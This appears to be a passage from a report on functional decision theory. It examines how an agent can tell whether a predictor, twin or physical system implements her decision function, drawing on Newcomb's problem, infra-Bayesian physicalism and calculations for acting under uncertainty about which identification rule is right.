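Newcomb's problem is a simple example if we consider only the contents of box B. The box is full with probability 99% if the agent's function returns "one box" and 1% if it returns "two boxes". The two distributions overlap by 2% (1% for a full box and 1% for an empty one), so her function was running with a probability of at least 98%. A rock's temperature has the same distribution whatever she decides, so the overlap is complete and the temperature gives her no reason to think that her function is running in the rock.

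The opposite twin passes this test as easily as an ordinary one, since her choice also reveals what the agent's function returned. But the agent has to know which kind of twin she has. Kosoy and Appel describe a case in which a physical state matches a program's output under one hypothesis and is the reverse under another. If someone averages the two hypotheses into one, the state appears not to depend on the output, and the computation seems to disappear. They avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis before averaging.

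The rule identifies programs that *the universe* runs, but not the objects that run them. Kosoy tells Filan that the number of copies isn't even well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two. An FDT agent can accept this, because she doesn't need a list of instances if she can find out what varies with her function. For example, the scribe's note varies with the calculator's output as surely as a second calculator's display does.

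However, the rule never shows that a program is *not* running. A closer look might always reveal some small feature of the world that depends on the program, so Kosoy and Appel can bound the probability from only one side. As a result, a selfish agent has to treat death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of herself as always welcome. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people seem able to imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest several responses, including accepting the result.

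The rule also depends on $\Theta$ to link programs with physics. Kosoy says that the prior must contain such links or the approach won't work. She would start from a prior that favours simple hypotheses and let evidence narrow it, which evidence can do to a good extent. An agent can run a program whose answer it doesn't know, read the screen and check the answer by hand. A made-up link between the program and a rock would fail this test. But each program has only one output, so the agent can never observe what the screen would have shown if the output had been different. It bases its belief about that on simplicity and on how the machine behaves with other programs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is therefore an account of computation in its own right, and a fairly strict one, but it does not refute the view that nothing makes one link between programs and physics correct.

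### Physical copies

If the agent's twin is an exact physical duplicate in exactly the same conditions, and the laws of nature are deterministic, the twin will do whatever the agent does. The agent can know this without any view about algorithms. The same reasoning covers the duplicate formed by chance, a case the mechanistic rule left unclear.

A criterion of physical sameness doesn't cover a simulation on a laptop, which has almost no physical structure in common with a brain. It may not cover ordinary twins either, because no two brains are exactly alike. The agent would have to say which differences she can ignore. If she ignores those that don't affect the choice, she is grouping physical states by their effects, as the better mapping accounts do.

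The physical facts also don't settle what she should do about her duplicate, since a CDT agent can accept them all and still defect. FDT's answer assumes that she is choosing on behalf of an algorithm. DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, objects that this is a substantive claim. People who use it to defend taking one box when both boxes are transparent are asking the agent to regard herself as an algorithm, over and above her concrete instantiation. A reply describes this as a claim about identity, in which a person is something like a class of equivalent programs. That view again requires an account of when two programs are equivalent.

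Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what the agent cares about. Suppose she values her twin's winnings as much as her own. Their combined winnings are $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if only one does, and $2,000 if both defect. Cooperating raises the total whatever the twin does, so even a CDT agent cooperates, and she needs no theory of computation to do so. But nobody else wins money in Newcomb's problem, so this change makes no difference there, and Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes. He thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

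### Acting under uncertainty about the rule

An agent who can't decide between the rules might still be able to choose. The following calculation is this report's own. Let $q$ be her credence that a predictor who is 99% accurate counts as an instance of her function. If the predictor does count, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both, as in the original problem. If not, taking both gains $1,000. Taking one box is better on average if

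$$979{,}000\,q > 1{,}000\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{1}{980}\approx 0.00102$$

This is the same threshold that came up earlier for degrees of implementation, but here $q$ measures her uncertainty about which rule is right. An agent who was 99% sure of the wide-content rule, and divided the other 1% among rules that include the predictor, would still take one box. If she also has some credence $r$ that the link runs the other way, as it did with the second-hand computer whose owner reads the printouts literally, the condition becomes $q-r>1/980$.

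The calculation assumes that there is a right rule for her to be uncertain about, and MacAskill's complaint is that there is no fact about which rule is right. If he is right, a credence of 50% would not describe her situation, just as it would not describe a borderline case of baldness. One commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers the objection about sameness of algorithms by saying that 0% and 100% are not probabilities. That is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it does not address MacAskill's complaint.

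The agent could treat "there is no fact" as if it meant "there is no dependence". Then $q$ becomes her credence that there is a fact and that it favours the predictor, and even someone 99% convinced by MacAskill would take one box. But this policy is her own addition to FDT. If there is no fact about which worlds to imagine, FDT assigns no values to her options and has no rule for using CDT's values instead.

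Averaging over rules also gives weight to instances she regards as absurd. Suppose she gives a little credence to a rule on which the US economy computes her function, and the mapping pairs "one box" with an economic state worth $30 trillion less than the state it pairs with "two boxes". Even if she is certain about the predictor, taking one box gains her only $979,000 from the boxes. If she cares about the national income, a credence of about one in 31 million in the economy is enough to reverse her choice.

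Another mapping reverses which economic state goes with which answer, and if she finds both mappings equally credible, they cancel. Their credibility must match almost exactly, since a difference of one in 31 million would outweigh the predictor. *Pragmatic FDT* could not rely on cancellation, because its agent adopts the single most profitable isomorphism instead of adding them up. Both mappings of the economy would look enormously profitable, and they would support opposite choices. The second step protects that agent by limiting the search to isomorphisms that are likely to hold, so she has to decide how likely an isomorphism must be.
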